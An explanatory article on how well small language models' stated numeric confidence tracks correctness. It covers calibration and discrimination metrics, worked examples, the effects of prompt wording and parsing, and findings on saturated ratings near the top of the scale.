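# Reliability of numeric self-confidence ratings in small language models

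## What a numeric confidence probe asks and how its answers are scored

A numeric confidence probe is a prompt for a language model to state, as a number, how likely its answer is to be correct. This number is the model's stated confidence. Developers use such probes because language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, and a number beside each answer could help readers decide which ones to check. Whether the number is reliable enough for this has to be tested, and most of the early evidence concerns large models.

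*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives an example of a numeric confidence probe. Asked "What is 952 – 55?", OpenAI's GPT-3 writes the answer 897 and then, on a line headed "Confidence", 61%. The answer is correct, but the 61% can only be judged across many answers. Of all the answers the model gives with 61% confidence, about 61 in a hundred should be correct. To score a probe, an experimenter therefore needs many questions with known answers, and records for each question the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct.

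Small models here have up to about 14 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). The cut-off is a convention, but it is roughly the largest size that still runs on an ordinary computer. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, ran eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a MacBook Air with 32 GB of memory. The compressed models took up 0.4 to 9.0 GB of disk, and a question took 0.14 to 2.55 seconds on average. People run models locally when their data is confidential, the device has no connection, or paying a provider for every query would cost too much.

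These are also the models that make the most mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy in Shen's study ranged from 25.5% for a model of 1 billion parameters to 91.8% for one of 14 billion. Anyone who deploys such a model has to decide which of its answers to let through, and stated confidence suggests a simple rule. Choose a threshold $\tau$. If the confidence $c_i$ on question $i$ is at least $\tau$, the answer stands; otherwise the question goes to a person, or to a larger and more expensive model. Shen describes the outcome of such a rule with two quantities, coverage and risk:

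$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau)=\frac{|\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}|}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{|\{i: c_i\ge\tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}|}{|\{i: c_i\ge\tau\}|}$$

Coverage is the share of the $N$ questions the model handles alone, and risk is the share of those it gets wrong. The threshold rule works only if confidence varies across questions and tends to be lower on wrong answers. If a model writes 95 after every answer, any threshold accepts either all of the answers or none.

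### How a model comes to write a number

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply each time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shen used a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.

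Printing a single token as the stated confidence can discard information. Suppose that after one answer a model gives the token "90" a probability of 0.5 and "60" a probability of 0.4, and that after another answer it gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. Greedy decoding prints 90 both times, so a person reading the text can't see the difference. In some of their experiments, Lin and colleagues avoided this loss by averaging the values of the model's five most probable tokens, weighted by probability.

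A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token when writing it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0. The log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. Open-weight models make these values available, so they can serve as an alternative measure of confidence that needs no probe. However, Lin and colleagues point out that log-probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, so a claim that a model could phrase in many ways may get a low probability in each phrasing, even when the model's other outputs firmly support it.

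### History: four papers of 2022 and 2023

Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned (trained further) the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own arithmetic answers, each labeled with GPT-3's actual accuracy on sums of that type. They then tested the model's written percentages on other types of question. On questions with several correct answers, the mean squared error of the confidence was 22.0%, against 34.1% for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the constant guess did slightly better, at 15.3% against 15.5%. They also tried models of 6 and 7 billion parameters but dropped them because they got so few sums right that writing 0% every time would have looked fairly well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported good calibration for models of up to 52 billion parameters, with smaller ones (from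 800 million) doing less well. They measured the probability that a model gave to the letter of a multiple-choice option, or to "True" when the prompt asked whether the model's own answer was true. The second measure was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. Their paper is weak evidence for or against the reliability of stated confidence, because these measures are token probabilities and they moved to another method after early experiments in training models to write a percentage in steps of ten showed no major gains.

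Two 2023 papers tested the probe on chat models without any extra training, and their results seemed to conflict. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five large models for a probability between 0 and 1 and compared it with a confidence computed from ten sampled answers. The written number usually did better. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.068 for the written number and 0.140 for the sampled confidence. A month later Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported heavy overconfidence, with most numbers between 80 and 100 and in multiples of five. The average calibration error was 0.377 for GPT-3.5, 0.180 for GPT-4 and 0.461 for Vicuna 13B, the only small model among the five tested. Part of the conflict arises because Tian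 and colleagues compared the written number with another confidence measure, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with perfect calibration. The questions also differed, since Tian and colleagues used short factual ones and Xiong and colleagues used a mixture that included arithmetic and professional law. Even in the work of Tian and colleagues, ChatGPT's error was 0.389 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, attribute the conflict to the prompts. When they ran a prompt from each paper on the same models and questions, the wording of Tian and colleagues gave better-calibrated numbers, especially in large models. Wording therefore explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because the tasks and comparisons also differed.

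### Three demands on a stated confidence

Yang and colleagues set out three things that a set of confidence scores should satisfy, and they treat calibration as the main one. Write $C$ for the stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are calibrated if

$$P(\text{answer is correct}\mid C=c)=c\quad\text{for every value } c.$$

A model that is right on 70% of the questions and writes 70% after each answer is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a reader judge any particular answer. Tian and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a system guessing at random between two options and always outputting 50% has a perfect calibration score.

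The second demand, informativeness, is meant to rule that out. Yang and colleagues measure it by the number of distinct values in the set of scores and by their variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-\bar c)^2,$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean confidence. Their reasoning is that a model makes mistakes and can't foresee every one of them, so its confidence ought to spread out. They back the choice of variance with a result about the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score splits into three parts:

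$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{E\big[(C-P(\text{correct}\mid C))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[P(\text{correct}\mid C)\big]}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, $P(\text{correct}\mid C)$ equals $C$, and resolution is the variance of the scores. Perfect calibration is doubtful for small models, and without it the variance may be only noise. Random numbers between 0 and 100, for example, would have many distinct values and a large variance.

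Meaningfulness, the third demand, concerns whole datasets. Scores should shift when the questions get harder. Yang and colleagues compare the distribution of scores on one dataset, $\mathcal{C}_D$, with the distribution over all datasets together, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL}(\mathcal{C}_D\,\|\,\mathcal{C}_{all})=\sum_{v}\mathcal{C}_D(v)\log\frac{\mathcal{C}_D(v)}{\mathcal{C}_{all}(v)}$$

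The sum runs over the confidence values $v$ and is zero when the dataset makes no difference to the scores. In tests by Yang and colleagues, average accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the easiest of ten datasets to 0.5 on the hardest, while confidence stayed high throughout. The divergence ignores the direction of a shift, so a model that gave higher confidence on harder questions would do as well on it as one that gave lower confidence. Yang and colleagues call the effectiveness of the measures for their second and third demands debatable.

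### The formulas for calibration error, AUROC and entropy

Most papers measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter divides the confidence scale into $B$ bins, puts each answer in the bin that its confidence falls into, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

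Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their mean confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and an ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

ECE values from different papers aren't always comparable because the papers calculate ECE differently. Shen uses ten bins of equal width, and Yang and colleagues use twenty. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, so the bins are narrower where predictions are concentrated. Tian and colleagues square the gap, so a gap of 0.3 becomes 0.09.

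ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, and it equals this difference when all the answers land in one bin. Numeric confidence probes often come close to this case. If a model's ratings stay near the top of the scale, its ECE is little more than its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the ECE falls whenever the model gets better at the task, even if its ratings don't change.

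Discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, needs its own measure. The usual one is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but there is an easier way to understand it. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0 if the wrong one does, and ½ if the two are equal. The AUROC is the average:

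$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

$R$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that confidence tends to be higher on the wrong answers. Each tied pair counts as half a point. If a model writes only a few different numbers, most pairs may be ties, which keeps the AUROC close to 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

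Xiong and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.525 for Vicuna 13B and 0.627 for GPT-4 across eight datasets. Agreement between repeated answers can do much better, but it takes several times as much computation. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548. The AUROC was 0.927 when Xiong and colleagues drew five answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence.

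Tian and colleagues report an AUC that is easily mistaken for the AUROC. It is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, so it rises with the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and writes the same confidence rating after every answer would have an AUC of about 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.5.

Entropy measures how varied the stated numbers are, without any reference to whether the answers were right. If a share $p_v$ of the answers carries the value $v$, the entropy in bits is

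$$H=-\sum_{v}p_v\log_2 p_v .$$

If a model always gives the same rating, the entropy of its ratings is 0 bits. If it uses several values equally often, the entropy is 1 bit for two values and 3.46 bits for the eleven multiples of 10 from 0 to 100. Entropy improves on a count of distinct values because it also reflects how often each one occurs. For example, a model that writes 95 in 999 cases and 40 in one has two distinct values but an entropy of about 0.01 bits.

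### Ten questions and three probes

A hypothetical example shows how these measures can give different results. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. Three probes ask for its confidence in each answer. Probe A gets a rating of 60 every time. Probe B gets 95 after each of the six right answers and 90 after each of the four wrong ones. Probe C gets 95 nine times, and 50 after one of the wrong answers.

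| | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.018 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.33 | 0.305 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

For Probe A, all ten answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is 0. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer (six times four) are tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

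Probe B separates the two groups completely, with the right answer having the higher confidence in all 24 pairs. Its ECE is still poor because 0.90 and 0.95 share the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.93 and accuracy is 0.60, a gap of 0.33. This figure depends on which bin includes 0.90, the border value. If the lower bin does, the four wrong answers have a bin to themselves with a gap of 0.90, the six right ones have a gap of 0.05, and the ECE becomes 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. Using twenty bins also gives 0.39. The choice of binning matters in practice because models favor round numbers, and the bin borders are round numbers.

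Probe C is closer to what small models tend to produce. Nine answers have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of two thirds, which adds 0.9 × 0.283 = 0.255 to the ECE, and the single answer rated 50 adds 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. That answer is wrong and is rated below all six right ones, so those six pairs add six points to the AUROC count. The other 18 pairs are ties and add half a point each, which makes the AUROC 15/24, or 0.625. It is above chance only because of the one answer rated 50. If that rating had been given to a right answer instead, the AUROC would have been 10/24, or 0.417. When a model gives nearly the same rating every time, it takes far more than ten questions to get a meaningful AUROC.

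Under the threshold rule with a threshold of 95, the model using Probe B answers six questions alone, all correctly, and passes on the other four. With Probe C it answers nine and gets three wrong. With Probe A it answers either everything, at a risk of 40%, or nothing, depending on the threshold. B is therefore the most useful of the three for deferral and A the least, but the ECE ranks them in the opposite order. The Brier score, which is meant to combine calibration and discrimination, also ranks A first and B last, because the penalty for B's ratings of 90 on wrong answers outweighs its perfect resolution.

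Probe B's perfect AUROC means that its ratings rank every right answer above every wrong one, but it doesn't show which ratings to trust. A user who takes the ratings at face value and accepts every answer rated 90 or higher will accept all four wrong answers. The perfect AUROC becomes useful only after someone has tested the model on questions with known answers and found that the cutoff lies between 90 and 95.

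Measures of variety fail in another way. C's variance is about thirty times B's, because C's one unusual number is far from the rest, but B has the higher entropy. Neither measure takes correctness into account. If the two numbers in Probe B are swapped, so that the model writes 90 when it is right and 95 when it is wrong, the number of distinct values, the variance and the entropy all stay the same. The ECE improves slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32, while the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.

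Some real results closely resemble Probe A. When Xiong and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step, it gave a confidence of 100% on every GSM8K problem. It solved 93.6% of them, so its ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but the identical ratings could not help anyone find the 6.4% it got wrong. Shen found a similar pattern in a small model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which had an accuracy of 89.2%, an ECE of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.509 on ARC-Challenge.

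Even a full set of measures can mislead if the experimenter pools different kinds of question. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten trivia questions right and three out of ten law questions, and writes 90 after every trivia answer and 30 after every law answer. Over all twenty questions, the ECE is 0, the variance is a satisfactory 0.09, and the distribution shifts with difficulty as the third demand requires. The pooled AUROC is 0.81, but the AUROC within each subject is only 0.5. The model could produce these ratings just by recognizing the subject, and they wouldn't help someone decide which of the ten law answers to check.

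## How the question is asked and how the reply is read

Before computing an ECE or an AUROC, an experimenter has to word the request, decide when to ask for the number, set a decoding rule and write a program to extract the number from the reply. Each choice can change the recorded confidence even if the model and the questions stay the same.

### Before or after the answer

A probe can ask for confidence before the model has answered or afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the two numbers as estimates of different probabilities. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the model's written reasoning and $\hat y$ its answer, they are

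$$p_{\text{before}}=P(\text{correct}\mid x),\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(\text{correct}\mid x,z,\hat y).$$

Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem in seven out of ten attempts. The ideal rating before answering is 70% every time, while the ideal rating afterwards is 100% on the seven correct attempts and 0% on the other three. A rating given beforehand can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still not help distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones.

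*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence ratings given before and after answering, using 1,800 samples per subject area and both open and closed models. In nearly all settings, ratings given after the answer were better calibrated and predicted correctness better, but the gains were generally modest. They were largest in mathematics, perhaps because a worked solution can expose a mistake that isn't apparent from the question alone. Even these later ratings were imperfectly calibrated in every subject area, particularly for the open models.

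### One call or two

Asking for the answer and the confidence rating in a single reply takes the least compute. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes such a prompt, which asks for a one-sentence answer and a score from 0 to 100 in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. One drawback is that the request for a rating is already in the prompt when the model answers, so changing the confidence wording may also change the answer.

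A second call avoids this because the answer is already fixed. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model first gives only the digit of a multiple-choice option. In a separate call, it receives the question with its answer and rates how likely that answer is to be correct. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the second call can include those steps too. Without them, the model would be judging only the bare answer.

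The experimenter also has to decide whether the answer being rated appears to come from the model or the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the same multiple-choice question with the answer placed in the model's turn of the conversation and in the user's turn, and reports that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used 99 trivia questions to compare confidence ratings given in the same call as the answer with ratings given in a second call. They tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is small. For DeepSeek, same-call ratings had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956, while second-call ratings had an ECE of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.920. DeepSeek's second-call ratings were underconfident,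 averaging 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909. For Sonnet, second-call ratings had a worse ECE (0.075 against 0.048) but a better AUROC (0.959 against 0.937). The AUROC differences are weak evidence because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps small models is indirect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on four sets of short factual questions. Only two were reasoning models, both Ministral models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across the four sets, the average AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.63 to 0.71 for this pair and from 0.59 to 0.65 for the instruction-tuned models. The pair's ECE was worse on all four sets, reaching 0.71 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The two groups also differ in size and maker, so reasoning may not have caused either difference.

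### Seventeen wordings

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of wordings, with 17 prompts, ten datasets and eleven models. The models date from January to July 2024, so they are several generations old. The paper's "tiny" group consists of Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B. It excludes the 2-billion-parameter Gemma because that model's confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

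Yang and colleagues' basic prompt asks for a "confidence score in percentage which measures how confident you are in your answer". A variant asks for "the probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that your answer is correct". Asking the tiny models for a probability improved their ratings more than anything else tried, though Yang and colleagues describe the benefit of simple prompts for these models as slight. The ratings became significantly less reliable when more elaborate prompts added worked examples, asked for four ranked guesses with a probability for each, or combined several techniques.

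Unlike the small models, the large ones, which ranged from 32 billion parameters to GPT-4o, benefited more from examples and ranked guesses than from simple rewording. The combined prompt worked best for them. It asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, tells the model to consider the difficulty of the task and the limits of its knowledge, and gives five examples. With this prompt, the large models' confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. Someone who copies a prompt that works well on a large model may therefore get worse confidence ratings from a small one.

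The benefit of the word "probability" is less certain than it looks, because two of Yang and colleagues' three comparisons also change the scale from 0–100 to 0–1. The third is a cleaner test because it keeps the scale at 0–1 and changes only the description of the score. The confidence intervals also account only for the sampling of questions, not for variation between repeated replies to the same prompt.

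Results from newer small models partly support the finding on examples. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without three worked examples, using the Brier score, where lower is better. The scores appear to measure confidence against the model's success rate over repeated attempts, so they aren't comparable with Brier scores based on single answers.

| | No examples | Three examples | Random confidence |
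|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.287 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.314 |

Few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) made both models' ratings worse on trivia, leaving Olmo's slightly worse than random numbers, but it helped a little on arithmetic word problems. An experimenter therefore can't assume that it will help a small model.

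### Copying a number from the prompt

A small model might also copy the confidence in an example, as Yang and colleagues found with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Their five examples had confidences of 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%. Models tend to give round numbers, so copies of these are easy to spot, and they appeared "heavily" in Gemma's replies. Before scoring, Yang and colleagues deleted every reply, from any model, whose confidence matched one of the examples in its prompt. Exact copying therefore can't explain why examples hurt the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

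*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found the opposite in other models. Its prompt illustrated the reply format with made-up answers and confidences such as 0.4 and 0.7, and changing these values had little effect on the ratings. Copying the example number has been documented in one very small model from 2024, and it is unclear how common it is among current ones. A simple check is to run the same questions with two different example numbers and see whether the ratings change to match.

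### Asking again in other words

If a rating measures how likely an answer is to be correct, it shouldn't depend much on how the experimenter phrases the request. Xia and colleagues turned this into a score. For each question they take the ratings $c_i^{(m)}$ obtained under several prompts $m$, keep only the prompts that led to an answer with the same meaning, and compute

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Std}_m\big(c_i^{(m)}\big),$$

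where Std is the standard deviation. They first varied the instruction for answering the question, in ten versions such as "Answer the question as short as possible", and left the confidence prompt alone. Robustness was 0.986, which means that ratings typically spread by 1.4 percentage points. They then varied the confidence prompt in seven ways, and robustness fell to 0.913, a spread of 8.7 points. The seven versions include different numeric ranges and two lists of phrases such as "Highly Likely", which Xia and colleagues converted to numbers. Some of the extra spread may come from that conversion. Ratings from models of up to 32 billion parameters agreed less well across the seven versions than ratings from larger models, especially when the prompt presented the phrases as lettered options.

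A model that writes 95 whatever the prompt would get a perfect robustness score of 1, so Xia and colleagues also measured whether confidence changes when the answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the ratings of the largest group with those of the smallest. On average, stated confidence differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between the two groups than within the largest one. When confidence was instead measured as the probability of the token "True" after a prompt asking whether the answer is true, this gap was 0.18 to 0.28. For example, when asked to name the capital of Cao Wei, a state in ancient China, Qwen 2.5 14B gave 0.95 to two spellings of the correct answer, Luoyang, and 0.85 to a different answer.

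Averages can also hide abrupt changes. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to a question about titanium under all ten answering instructions, but it stated a confidence of 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. The model is far from small, and Xia and colleagues present this as an individual case, but it shows that changing the answering instruction can reverse a model's confidence even when its answer stays the same.

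Meyer and colleagues measured how such shifts affect decisions. They kept each answer fixed and asked again for confidence in it, once as a probability of being correct on a 0–100 scale and once as a probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from one. They compared both with the rating from their original second call.

| | Mean shift | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed the 0.8 threshold |
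|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, reworded | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reworded | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reversed | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

With 99 questions, these percentages mean that between four and nine answers crossed the threshold. If a person checked every answer rated below 0.8, whether those answers were checked would depend on the prompt's wording. Part of the shift may be unrelated to wording, because Sonnet's interface doesn't let the user set the temperature and even an identical prompt might produce a different rating the second time. Meyer and colleagues don't report repeating the unchanged prompt to measure this variation. A test of a small model should include such a repeat or use greedy decoding throughout.

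### From the reply to a number

The model's reply is text, and a program called a parser has to extract a number from it. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, a reply of "0.9" could mean 0.9% or 90%. A reply of "80–90%" contains two numbers. If the model begins with a sentence about the question and the experimenter has capped the reply at a few tokens, the text may stop before any number appears.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited this step in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding and asked for confidence in a follow-up call limited to eight tokens. Their parser accepts forms such as "75%", "0.75" and "75 out of 100" and rejects partial replies and replies with several values. They ran 500 examples for each combination of model, dataset and answering prompt, and recorded the parse rate, the share of replies from which the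 parser could read a confidence. They excluded combinations with a parse rate below 0.80 from their calibration averages.

Mistral 7B's parse rate collapsed under one answering prompt. The table shows its parse rates for four versions of the answering prompt. The confidence question, which asks for a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0, is the same in every column.

| Dataset | Plain instruction | Instruction first | Three examples | No instruction |
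|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, up to ten options) | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 |

On SST-2, the parser could read 1 of 500 replies under the first prompt and 494 of 500 under the last. The average over the whole table is 0.66, but most of the model's failures come from a single column. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't identify a cause. For multiple-choice questions, the plain instruction tells the model to answer with only the letter of the correct option, and the model may still be following that instruction when it is asked for a number.

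Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised Mistral's five parse rates in the first column, for example from 0.206 to 0.776 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.002 to 0.324 on SST-2. All stayed below 0.80, although Karmakar and Chatterjee count ARC-Challenge as having passed. Two years earlier, Yang and colleagues left the Mistral and Falcon families out of their study because they couldn't get replies in the right format. Excluding such models makes small models as a group look easier to question than they are.

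A model's confidence rating can be readable and still be far too high. On MMLU-Pro, the five main instruction-tuned models in the audit answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Google's Gemma 3 4B had the largest gap, with 15.7% accuracy and average confidence of about 94%. The ratings were also 25 to 60 points above the probability the models gave their chosen letter, so the token probabilities reflected at least some of the doubt missing from the written ratings.

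The confidence prompt in this audit included an example, "e.g. 0.8", which models may again have copied. A model that always copied it would have a mean confidence of 0.80. Adding each model's gap to its accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 0.90 to 0.98 for four of the models, so copying can't be the main explanation for them. For Llama 3.2 3B the mean is about 0.83, so copying remains possible. The percentage wording, which used 75% as its example, also affected Llama the most. Llama's gap fell from 60 points to 32, but the 32 comes from only one answering prompt because the others fell below the required parse rate. The gap changed by less than 10 points for the other four models.

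These gaps come from hard questions with many options. On the other four datasets, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. The MMLU-Pro result therefore shows how far off small models' ratings can be on difficult material, but subtracting 60 points from every rating would be wrong.

### Errors in marking the answers

A program also marks each answer right or wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee's default scorer for multiple-choice questions looks for the answer letter at the start of the reply. When they told the models to think step by step, replies began with words such as "Looking" or "First", and the scorer marked most of them wrong. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. Measured accuracy was 75.5% when another scorer searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer", and 80.8% when each model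 had to add a single letter after its reasoning.

An error of this size would ruin any measurement of confidence. If a model rated every answer at 90%, its ECE would be 0.10 with the accuracy from the ordinary prompts and 0.76 with the faulty scorer, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model was extremely overconfident. Smaller marking errors also distort the result, but by less. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their program had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. After they corrected these marks and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%.

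### Replies without a number

Karmakar and Chatterjee, like many experimenters, exclude replies without a readable number from their calibration figures. This is harmless if the excluded replies resemble the rest, but they may not. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and the parser finds no number in 20% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The calibration figures would then cover 84 answers, 48 of them right, and the model's accuracy would appear to be 57% instead of 60%.

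| | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| No number found | 12 | 4 | 16 | 75% |
| Scored answers | 48 | 36 | 84 | 57% |

The model now seems to be right 57% of the time, although its answers haven't changed. If it wrote 90% whenever it gave a number, the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 30 points to 33. If the two loss rates were swapped, the scored set would have 54 right and 32 wrong answers, an accuracy of 63%, and the model would look less overconfident than it is. The parse rate would be 84% in the first case and 86% in the second, both above the audit's threshold of 80%.

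The effect on AUROC can be much larger. The full set has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, but the scored set has only 48 × 36 = 1,728, or 72%. If the AUROC on the scored answers is 0.65, those pairs contribute 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.468 to the AUROC for all 100 answers. The missing 28% of pairs could add anything from 0 to 0.28, depending on what numbers the model would have given. With a parse rate of 84%, the AUROC for the full set could therefore lie anywhere between 0.47 and 0.75, though the ends of that range are extreme cases.

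An experimenter can lose fewer replies by asking again, or by restricting decoding so that the model can only write a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* instead reads the probability the model gives to each percentage from 0% to 100%, so there is no written reply to parse. But each of these methods changes the measurement, and a number the model had to write may mean less than one it wrote freely.

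When a system passes doubtful answers to a person, the simplest way to handle a missing rating is to count it as below the threshold. Suppose that 60 of the 84 scored answers in the example are above the threshold. The model then handles 60% of the questions alone. Dividing by the number of scored answers instead would give 71%, which would suggest that a person needs to handle 29 of every 100 questions, when the correct number is 40.

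## Constant and near-constant answers

A small model may answer every confidence probe with a readable number that hardly changes from one question to the next. Stated confidence is saturated when it clusters at the top of the scale. The ceiling rate measures this clustering as the share of answers with confidence at or above a high threshold, here 95%. In the extreme case, the output is degenerate, meaning that it is constant or varies too little to be used to tell questions apart.

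### Seven models and 524 trivia questions

The most direct evidence on saturation in small models is a single-author preprint, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. Cacioli (2026) tested seven models trained to follow instructions: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. All seven ran in compressed form on one consumer graphics card and answered the same 524 TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding. The prompt told the model that it was answering trivia questions and asked for a rating in the same reply: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100."

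Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in April 2026 and reports no later change to them. Cacioli predicted that the mean ceiling rate would exceed 60%, and it was 91.7%. Rates ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%, and six of the seven models were above 87%. Cacioli also predicted that at least four of the seven would fail a validity screen, and all seven did.

Two of the seven models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 readable replies each. Their ratings must have varied at least a little, although Cacioli describes their output as a constant. A constant rating would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and all seven models scored higher, from 0.527 for Qwen 2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B.

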